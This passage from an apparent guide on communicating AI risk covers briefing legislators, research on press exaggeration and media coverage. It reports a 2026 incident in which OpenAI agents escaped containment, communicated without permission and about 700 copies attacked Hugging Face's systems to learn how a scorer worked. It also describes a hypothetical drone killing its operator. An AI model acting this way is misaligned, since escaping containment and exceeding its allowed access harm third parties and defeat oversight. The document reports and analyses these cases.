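García Martínez has warned that parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, and she treats signatures as proof that their praise is sincere, but people can also sign out of politeness. Some supporters signed by email without any briefing, and ControlAI estimates that between five and ten did so because constituents had written to them. Andrea reports that lawmakers often come to a meeting never having heard of the risks of superintelligence and support the campaign by the end of it. That leaves them less than an hour to learn how the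 systems work, what experts disagree about and why a particular law would help. Later signatories could also take their cue from colleagues who had already signed, so their signatures are weaker evidence of understanding than the first ten.

A politician who signs ControlAI's statement doesn't necessarily support everything ControlAI wants. The statement calls for binding regulation, Sobel's amendment proposes emergency powers, and the campaign now seeks a prohibition on superintelligence. A newspaper would therefore be wrong to report that "125 lawmakers back a ban". Speeches are better evidence than signatures because the official record of debates shows whether members can explain the risk in their own words and answer an opponent.

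### Fifty meetings in Washington

An earlier account from the United States makes more modest claims about what briefings achieve. In May and June 2023 a campaigner named Akash, who was working with the Center for AI Safety, had between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff, which he and hath discuss in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Like García Martínez, he wrote to strangers, and many replied. He had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but found them curious, grateful for someone who would answer basic questions, and extremely busy.

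Few of them did anything afterwards. Many seemed sincerely worried but were glad to leave the problem to others. In about one office in ten, the member of Congress was interested enough to consider introducing or shaping a bill. Akash found about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move legislation. He thinks most of the trip's value came from finding such people.

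He met mainly with junior and mid-level aides and did not ask for signatures, so his results are not directly comparable with ControlAI's. If he had asked offices to endorse a statement, he might have reported a more impressive number without gaining any allies beyond the four he did.

He would do several things differently. Staffers often asked whether he had draft legislation, and he didn't. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* mentions that the Center for AI Policy later prepared a model bill. He had written more than 20 pages for a government consultation, but a single printed page was more useful. He had also mentioned loss of control only as one item in a long list of dangers, and later wished he had emphasized it more. Campaigners are often tempted to play down loss of control because fraud and cyberattacks are easier to discuss with a stranger, but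 an aide who hears only about those cannot accurately report what the campaigner fears most.

### Experiments on politicians and evidence

Neither campaign can show what its audience would have believed without a briefing. On other topics, researchers have tested the effect of briefing politicians by randomly choosing which ones receive information.

The most encouraging results come from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with officials from 2,150 municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, valued large studies more than small ones and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. In another, telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

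Adam Zelizer found that members of an American state legislature who received a staff briefing on a bill were more likely to co-sponsor it (*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, 2018).

A reminder letter is cheap, has no obvious opponents and is within a mayor's power. None of this is true of a treaty on superintelligence. The Brazilian results support García Martínez's advice to offer a specific next step, but they do not show that a briefing can produce a law on AI.

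Officials handle uncertainty less well. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville gave policymakers and development workers the results of programme evaluations. Participants changed their minds more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. They also paid too little attention to the margin of error, treating a vague estimate much like a precise one. A minister who hears that the risk is "10 per cent, with very wide uncertainty" will probably remember only the 10 per cent. It is safer to leave the figure out, or to say first that nobody can calculate it. It is unknown whether the preference for good news extends to warnings about AI, but if it does, officials will be more receptive to reassuring briefings.

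*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which researchers showed 954 Danish local politicians figures on how well different providers of a public service performed, and asked which had done better. The question had a correct answer, but when politicians knew which provider was public and which was private, those who favoured one or the other tended to misread figures that went against their preference. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this. Instead, prior attitudes had more influence when politicians received more evidence, perhaps because more figures gave them more to dispute.

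The Brazilian and Danish results are compatible because few mayors have strong views about tax reminders, while the Danish left and right disagree about whether services should be public or private. Like the mayors, most of the staffers Akash met in 2023 had no settled opinion, in their case on AI, but that is changing as the American parties take sides. If a legislator already has a fixed position, citing another study will probably help little, and a briefer might do better to ask what evidence the legislator would accept.

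Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested whether politicians become more careful when they expect to be fact-checked. Before the 2012 American elections, they sent letters to some of the 1,169 state legislators in their study, warning of the damage that a bad rating from fact-checkers could do. *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) reports that 1.0 per cent of the legislators who were sent these letters later received a negative rating or had their accuracy publicly questioned, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others. The difference rests on about two dozen cases, and some legislators may have avoided trouble by saying less. A briefer can still use the idea by telling a politician which sentence critics will attack, which nobody seems to have done for Senator Murphy before his post about chemistry.

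### Companies and ministers

Campaigners mostly talk to backbenchers, while companies talk to ministers, who can act without persuading anyone else. lgonza and a co-writer counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the AI industry and its supporters in British government disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all organisations outside the industry had 28 in total. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister anywhere in government.

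The true total is higher, because the disclosures leave out special advisers, informal contacts and ordinary MPs. The comparison with ControlAI is also uneven, as its compilers say, because ControlAI concentrates on Parliament. A minister responsible for technology has good reason to meet technology companies. The entries show who got meetings and how often, but very little about what anyone said.

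García Martínez cites similar figures for Washington, where Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024. Those lobbyists also worked on tax, competition and privacy, so it would be misleading to call them all AI lobbyists.

Companies know things that campaigners and professors don't, such as how an unreleased model performed in tests, but they choose what to mention. Several MPs told García Martínez that technology firms usually came to talk about benefits. Some firms overstate, as Andreessen Horowitz did when it told the House of Lords that the "black box" problem was solved. Omissions can mislead just as much. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hacked into a German website in May and turned it into a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks without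 making it public. A legislator who relied on OpenAI's account of its recent incidents that August would not have learned about the hack.

### Geoffrey Hinton's closed session

A scientist as famous as Hinton can attract senators who would not attend a campaign group's briefing. On 16 September 2026 he spoke to members of both houses of Congress at the invitation of Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had announced the meeting as a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, names two other speakers, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face.

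Sanders had taken a side before he hosted the event. At the start of the month he had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for offenders, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). He invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. None of the three announced speakers was likely to argue that the danger is exaggerated.

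HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that because this was a briefing, not a hearing, nobody took minutes or gave evidence under oath. The public knows only what participants told reporters afterwards. One remark by Hinton spread around the world and changed as it was repeated.

| Source | What Hinton is supposed to have said |
|---|---|
| NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) | Asked how long lawmakers have to act: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" |
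| Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* | He told lawmakers that humans have about a year to control AI |
| Headline of SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), from South Korea | Without safeguards, humans will probably lose control within a year |

Hinton was giving a deadline for legislation. The Korean article reports this correctly, but its headline presents the deadline as a forecast of when disaster will strike. Hinton could be proved wrong about that forecast by the following autumn. Mint also writes that the expected date of "general intelligence", meaning AI that matches people, had moved closer, but Hinton was talking about superintelligence.

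The year is a guess even in the most accurate version. Hinton's reasons were that many researchers now expect superintelligence within a few years and that AI has begun to design better AI. He is well placed to judge whether AI is designing better AI, but not how quickly companies and other governments will react.

The senators left the briefing alarmed. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that only the last few minutes remained to gain meaningful control of AI agents. Kennedy said that even a 1 per cent chance of danger to humanity from a superior AI would deserve serious attention, and that Congress was not ready to seek a global solution. SBS reports that he had separately asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring an off-switch for AI agents, and that his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Talks between the parties on older proposals had resumed, but mainly because of the Hugging Face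 attack. The session seems to have increased the concern of people already worried enough to attend, but there is no sign yet that it advanced a bill.

In a private meeting, a senator can ask a basic question without looking foolish on television, but the meeting can still leave a record. For a Senate forum on AI in November 2023, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, submitted a five-page public statement. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) says that existing systems do not threaten humanity's existence, but that building smarter-than-human AI with current knowledge "will" lead to loss of control. He does not mention experts who disagree. Because his claims are in writing, a sceptical senator could show them to one of those experts.

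### Neutral advisers

Some legislatures employ people to explain science without recommending a policy. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has served both Houses since 1989. Its staff read the research, interview specialists from universities, industry and campaign groups, and write short notes that outside experts review before publication.

The US Congress had a larger equivalent, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and its staff wrote about 750 reports that set out options and their likely consequences. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they stopped its funding to save about $20 million a year. Critics said its reports came too late to inform decisions, duplicated other work and leaned to the left. Its defenders replied that Congress spent far more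 on programmes the office could have shown to be flawed. The Congressional Research Service and a technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, now do some of the same work.

Universities fill part of the gap. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) reports that 28 congressional staffers, including aides to a Democratic representative and a Republican senator, attended a three-day AI workshop at Stanford University in August 2023. Stanford HAI (2023), the institute that ran the workshop, said Congress had to understand AI to regulate it effectively. Three days allow far more explanation than 45 minutes, but few offices can spare an aide for that long.

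Neutral advisers also have weaknesses. They rely on published evidence, so they usually don't know about a company's unpublished tests. Careful review takes months, and a model can be out of date by then. The British office wrote its January 2024 note on AI policy before AI agents had broken into any computer systems. Advisers who must be fair to every side may also give a minority view the same weight as a majority view, as reporters once did with climate change. Because they avoid making recommendations, a legislator can finish a good note without knowing what to ask for.

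### Checking one briefing against another

| Who briefs | What they usually know best | What they tend to leave out | A question to ask them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups | The argument for a danger and a specific request | Experts who disagree, and the costs of the policy | "Which respected researcher thinks you are wrong, and why?" |
| Companies | Their own systems and plans | Failed tests, incidents, and how a rule would affect their profits | "What have you found that you have not published?" |
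| Famous scientists | How the technology works, within their field | How far colleagues disagree, and where their own expertise ends | "Is that a result or your personal guess?" |
| Parliamentary researchers and universities | The published evidence | Recent or secret findings, and a recommendation | "What has changed since you finished this?" |

A legislator with three staff can usually investigate one claim from a briefing, though not all of them. An aide could ask the briefer to write down the most important claim and its source. The aide could then send it to someone with the opposite interest and ask for the strongest objection, and parliamentary researchers could say whether the published evidence supports the claim or the objection. If a peer had done this with Andreessen Horowitz's claim in 2023, any researcher in the field could have told her within a day that the problem was unsolved.

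Answers from opponents are most useful where they agree. If ControlAI and an AI company both say that developers cannot fully explain a model's answers, a legislator can probably rely on that claim, because the company would prefer the opposite to be true. Agreement between allies is weaker evidence; ControlAI's advisers cite the statement that Hinton signed, so a senator who hears from them and then from Hinton has not heard from two independent sources.

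## Working with journalists

A reporter covering AI risk often has only a few hours, an editor who asks why the story matters today, and readers who may see only the headline. She needs something new, a person to quote, a document to check and an independent source who is available to comment. Boykoff (2007) examined American newspaper and television coverage of climate change and traced much of its weakness to journalists' preference for personal, dramatic and novel stories. A film star's warning about extinction has all three qualities, while a survey of 1,580 researchers offers at most novelty.

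The press release can introduce errors before the reporter starts, and more can enter after she has finished. A sub-editor, who is one step further from the research, normally writes the headline, and other outlets may rewrite the article without calling anyone.

### Exaggeration in press releases

University press offices write much of the exaggeration in the news that scientists often blame on reporters. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

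| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause when the study found only a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying research on animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures do not prove that the releases misled the reporters, since a scientist who oversells a finding in the release may also oversell it on the phone. But the pattern is strong, and *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) found it again in releases from 2014 and 2015. Exaggeration also did not clearly bring more coverage. Of the releases that overstated a cause, 57 per cent got at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of those that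 didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

Much the same team then tested a remedy in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine press offices sent the researchers 312 releases before publication, and the researchers decided at random which changes to suggest. They suggested a headline and main claim no stronger than the evidence for some releases, a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect for others, and both changes for a third group. The remaining releases got only a harmless change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices were free to refuse, and they adopted 66 of the 111 proposed sentences about cause.

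The randomised comparison showed only a small effect. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of news stories when the researchers had set out to correct the claims in the press release, and in 52 per cent otherwise. Many releases in the comparison group were already cautious, which would hide a larger effect. When Adams and colleagues instead grouped the releases by their content, 60 per cent of headlines matched the evidence after an accurate release and 32 per cent after an inaccurate one. This second comparison was not randomised, so the difference may partly reflect careful press offices dealing with careful reporters. Neither comparison suggested that cautious releases received less coverage.

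When a press release included a caveat about cause, only 20 per cent of news stories included one, and no story did when the release had none. A source who puts a caveat in the fourth paragraph should therefore expect most reporters to leave it out, which is another reason to state the limit in the main claim.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that university press releases overstated causes less often after the 2014 study, though other pressures may have contributed. All this research concerns health, where a reporter can usually compare the release with a journal article. Many claims about AI first appear in a company's blog post or a campaign group's statement, which no outside scientist has reviewed.

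### Whom reporters quote on AI

In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. *Making Robots Public* (Wolfson College, Cambridge, 2019) lists them as the *Telegraph*, the *Mail*, the *Guardian*, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of *Wired*. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. The institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* adds that outlets often repeated companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do.

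Calling a professor does not always get a reporter a source independent of industry, because many AI researchers also work for companies or take their money. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) raised this difficulty in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a follow-up on the academics whom reporters quote.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Coverage rose about tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and words for danger and warning became more common. Reporters also wrote more often about "AI risks" without specifying what was at risk, a phrase that doesn't tell readers whether to worry about their jobs, their money or their lives.

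*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest count of which AI risks reporters describe. It covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model listed the harms that each article described. In North America, 50.9 per cent of these harms were societal and 6.7 per cent were existential. In Europe, 9.0 per cent were existential.

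These shares are approximate. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are underrepresented. They checked the model against 300 articles that one of them had labelled by hand. It did well at recognising whether an article described any effect of AI, but sorting harms into categories is harder. The sample ends well before the attack on Hugging Face.

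A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared American outlets by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other people who misuse AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about its social, economic and environmental harms. A source who talks to both will probably get different questions about the same event.

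### Too much alarm, or too little respect

Some critics complain that the press repeats alarm about AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that readers get the science-fiction version of the story, and quotes Nick Diakopoulos, who co-authored both studies by Allaham and colleagues, on the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. Nirit Weiss-Blatt says that reporters draw attention away from discrimination and other present harms by putting possible extinction first. Horvathova's master's dissertation on British coverage, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, examines who promotes the extinction story and whose voices are missing from it.

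People who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously complain that reporters treat their concern as eccentric. In March 2023 a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die if AI development continued, and people in the briefing room laughed. Such warnings became harder to laugh at two months later, because of who signed the statement about extinction. Researchers have studied this complaint much less than the first, so the evidence for it is mostly anecdotes like this one.

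The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions articles about extinction that editors illustrated with a robot from the *Terminator* films. The same picture frightens some readers and leads others to think of the subject as a film plot.

The figures from Allaham and colleagues are evidence against the claim that extinction dominates the news, though a count of articles gives a short item on page 20 the same weight as a front page. They can't show whether 7 per cent is too much, because that depends on how likely the reader thinks extinction is. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate will think it far too little. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper that found less hype than critics had assumed. The study instead found a recurring theme of "open-ended technological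 inevitability", which could still discourage readers by suggesting that nobody can influence what happens.

### When balance misleads

False balance means giving two sides similar weight when the evidence strongly favours one. The best-known study of it, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. In 53 per cent of the 636 articles sampled, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Climate scientists were not evenly divided, so reporters misled readers about the science by following a rule meant to ensure fairness.

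*Journalistic Balancing Act?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, called this a case for censorship. Inkstain, a blog by the journalist John Fleck, raised more careful objections. Its *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cited surveys in which most Americans accepted the scientific consensus, and argued that balanced coverage could not have confused them as much as the study implied. Inkstain (2008) added that the study conflated what scientists had found with what governments should do about it. Scientists largely agreed that people were warming the planet, but whether to impose mandatory cuts immediately was a political question, on which reporters had good reason to quote opponents.

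The same distinction helps with AI. Experts disagree about the risk of extinction, as the AI Impacts surveys show, so a reporter who quotes both Hinton and Yann LeCun is describing the field fairly. Presenting either man as a lone crank would be misleading. But quoting only these two famous opponents may leave readers unaware that many researchers hold views in between.

Other claims about AI have no serious opposition. OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirm that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so giving equal space to someone who denies the break-in would be false balance. A reporter can still fairly ask whether OpenAI benefits from publicity about how capable its models are. Sims (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company*, raised the possibility that this was "a very convenient story". Before deciding whom to call, the reporter can divide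 the story into separate claims and check which ones specialists dispute.

A good sceptic is also worth looking for, because a reporter who quotes only a dismissive one-liner is being unfair to the sceptics too. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs the main objections because critics had mostly made them in the popular media and academics had given them little rigorous treatment.

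### The drone test that nobody ran

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that when its operator told it not to attack, it killed the operator to remove the obstacle. "We were training it in simulation", he said, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*.

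Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), writing for the Society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, presented his remarks as an account of a "simulated test". Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* notes that they chose the heading "Is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. The passage began to spread on 1 June, about a week after the conference. Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, was among those who copied it that day, and news sites around the world ran the story.

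Vice's technology site, Motherboard, asked the Society for comment. According to Gizmodo Australia, the Society replied that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces the full correction, dated 2 June, in which Hamilton says, "We've never run that experiment". He adds that the Air Force has not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated, but that no test is needed to see that the outcome is plausible.

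Most reporters had repeated their source accurately. He was a named officer with a relevant job, and a respected society had published his words. But the society's article only recorded his talk, so it did not independently confirm what he said. The Air Force denied the story once a reporter asked, and it would have told the same thing to anyone who called before publishing.

The correction came quickly but did not replace every copy of the original claim. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has an accurate new headline and a clear update at the top, but its web address still contains the claim that a simulation "ended with the drone going rogue".

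People who learn that the story was false can also draw the wrong conclusion. Hamilton's thought experiment illustrates a real problem, which is that a system trained to earn points may find ways to earn them that its designers did not want. About a decade ago, for example, a program in a boat-racing video game learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Hamilton could have described that case, or introduced his own differently:

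> In a hypothetical scenario nobody has tested, a drone that earns points for hitting targets might attack anyone who stopped it from scoring.

### The attack on Hugging Face, in July and in August

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI system that works through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible and had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had looked for secret information they could use to cheat, but did not use the word "rogue".

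Some headlines stayed close to OpenAI's own description, such as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Others attributed a stronger word, "rogue", to the company, including *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). The word is defensible, since no person had told the models to attack another company. But it suggests that the models rebelled against their makers, whereas OpenAI had described models that went to extreme lengths to pass a test. A reporter who thinks "rogue" fits can use it in her own voice instead of attributing it to OpenAI.

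Fortune (2026) erred in the other direction a week later with the subheading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task".

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their findings change several parts of the story.

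| Question | July accounts | August reports |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | One "agent" (Cameron), or "models" without a number (The Straits Times) | About 1,200 exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk and colleagues) |
| What did they want? | Solutions to the test (OpenAI) | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked (Wijk and colleagues), though looking up solutions was "a primary driver" (OpenAI) |
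| Did they know it was off limits? | No (Fortune) | They recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway (Wijk and colleagues) |
| When did the behaviour begin? | During a security test (The Straits Times) | In May, when agents in training left one another messages and got onto the internet (OpenAI) |

The number 700 could mislead readers as easily as "one agent" did. The agents were separate running copies of a few models, not 700 different AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of copies, so most took no part. The conditions also matter because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. But OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, and of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack,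 more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

The two August accounts of the motive differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI also explains that most of the agents already had the answer the test required. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it, and the break-in did not improve their scores. "AI stole the answers to its exam" is a natural summary of the July statement, but it leaves out that most of the agents kept going after they had the answer. As in the blackmail test, the only evidence about motives is what the models wrote.

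Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report and suggested changes to its emphasis and tone. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from redactions they point out. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, called the incident a "major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and marked this as her personal opinion. A reporter who attributed the phrase to "the independent report" would be presenting her opinion as one of the report's findings.

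OpenAI itself caused one of the July errors. Its first statement mentioned a "pre-release model", which sounds like a product about to go on sale, and Sims described the model as "still in pre-release". A week later OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

By late August, coverage had turned to what the company had known. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, but readers could think it means that senior staff had ignored a clear danger. In OpenAI's account, one team noticed some of the activity in late May, and the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. CyberScoop, in *OpenAI*, reports the company's conclusion that this was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish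 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also reported what the company had still not disclosed, which is good practice when a company investigates itself.

First accounts matter because politicians respond to them. In the Reuters story about OpenAI's July statement, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar was already calling for mandatory safety tests. According to The Decoder, METR has since suggested that independent researchers could quickly publish a narrow first report and investigate the causes afterwards, so that reliable facts come out sooner.

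### The Science Media Centre

The Science Media Centre in London has helped reporters with other contested areas of science since 2002. When a story breaks, its staff ask researchers for short written comments and email these to newsrooms, often within hours. Before a journal publishes a controversial study, they collect outside opinions so that reporters can quote somebody who didn't work on it. With the Academy of Medical Sciences, the centre also developed labels that go at the top of a press release and show whether other scientists have reviewed the research, what kind of study it was, and whether it involved people, animals or cells.

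Critics of the centre include Connie St Louis, who taught science journalism at City University London. She argued in 2013 that its service encourages reporters to be passive, because they can file an article quoting several experts without having found any of them. Others object that part of its funding comes from companies. Andy Williams, who worked on the 2014 study of press releases and the later trial, also examined coverage of a British dispute about embryos that combine human and animal material. He and a colleague concluded that the centre and its allies had run an effective publicity campaign for one side.

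Its defenders reply that it caps each donor's contribution, and that a hurried reporter would otherwise have only the press release. That is a good answer when most specialists agree and the public hasn't heard from them. It is weaker for AI risk, because the choice of experts can decide whether an article is alarming or reassuring, and many of those experts depend on AI companies or on donors who worry about extinction. A similar service for AI would need to publish how it chooses its experts and who pays them.

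### A procedure for sources

A source can do most of what the centre does without setting up an institution.

1. Send the main claim in writing, in the exact words you are willing to see in print. Hamilton's troubles began with a spoken sentence in the wrong tense.
2. State the conditions in the first sentence. For the Hugging Face attack, this could be: "During a hacking test with reduced safeguards, about 700 copies of OpenAI's models joined an attack on another company that nobody had ordered."
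3. Name a respected sceptic, give the reporter a way to reach them, and explain which part of the claim they dispute. The reporter will probably look for one anyway, and may find somebody who disputes the wrong part.
4. Stay near the phone until the article appears. Few newsrooms will show you a draft, but many reporters will check a number or a quotation. Ask who is writing the headline, and offer a short version that is still true by itself.
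5. If something is wrong, tell the reporter within hours, and send the correct sentence along with the complaint. Contact any large outlets that have rewritten the article as well, because they may never see the first one's correction.

The same applies to a source's own mistakes. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the changes to the companies' accounts would have been a failure only if the companies had made them silently. OpenAI put dated updates above its July statement and left the original text below, so a reporter can see what the company believed on each date. But the original text still includes the phrase "pre-release model", so a reader who skips the updates will get the wrong idea.

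## Measuring whether an appeal changed what people believe

A campaign can count views, signatures and newspaper articles within a day of a celebrity's appeal. These counts don't show that anyone changed their mind, because people who already agreed also watch and sign. To find out what an appeal did, researchers need to estimate what the same audience would have thought without it. The best way is to randomly assign some people to hear the appeal and others not to. Apart from the appeal, the two groups then differ only by chance, and researchers can calculate how big a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

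### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

Critics say warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, a warning from Geoffrey Hinton could leave the public less worried about biased hiring software.

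Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines changed people's beliefs about AI's harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

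The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. An asterisk marks the results that luck is unlikely to explain.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
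| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The exception was Study 2, where concern fell by 0.42 points, a result that would pass the usual test of statistical significance if taken alone. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to pass that test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed the threshold, and they found no fall in the larger Study 3. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is therefore a better summary than the "do not distract" in their title.

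The experiments are also limited because participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the results are only weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately and could rate all of them highly, whereas an editor has to choose which to put on the front page.

Many critics are more concerned about such choices than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the political agenda. Researchers would have to track budgets and parliamentary time to study that. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* nevertheless concluded from the experiments that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously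 in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

### Fear, hope and an argument about music

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford, randomly dividing 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article on how AI could lead to catastrophe, written to arouse fear, hope, or first one and then the other. The fourth was a control group. The frightening article raised readers' sense of danger most. Among its readers, 9 per cent rated the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

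All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one did so most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna posted her results omitted this caveat and stated that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". She also tested only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone might explain each article's effect. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

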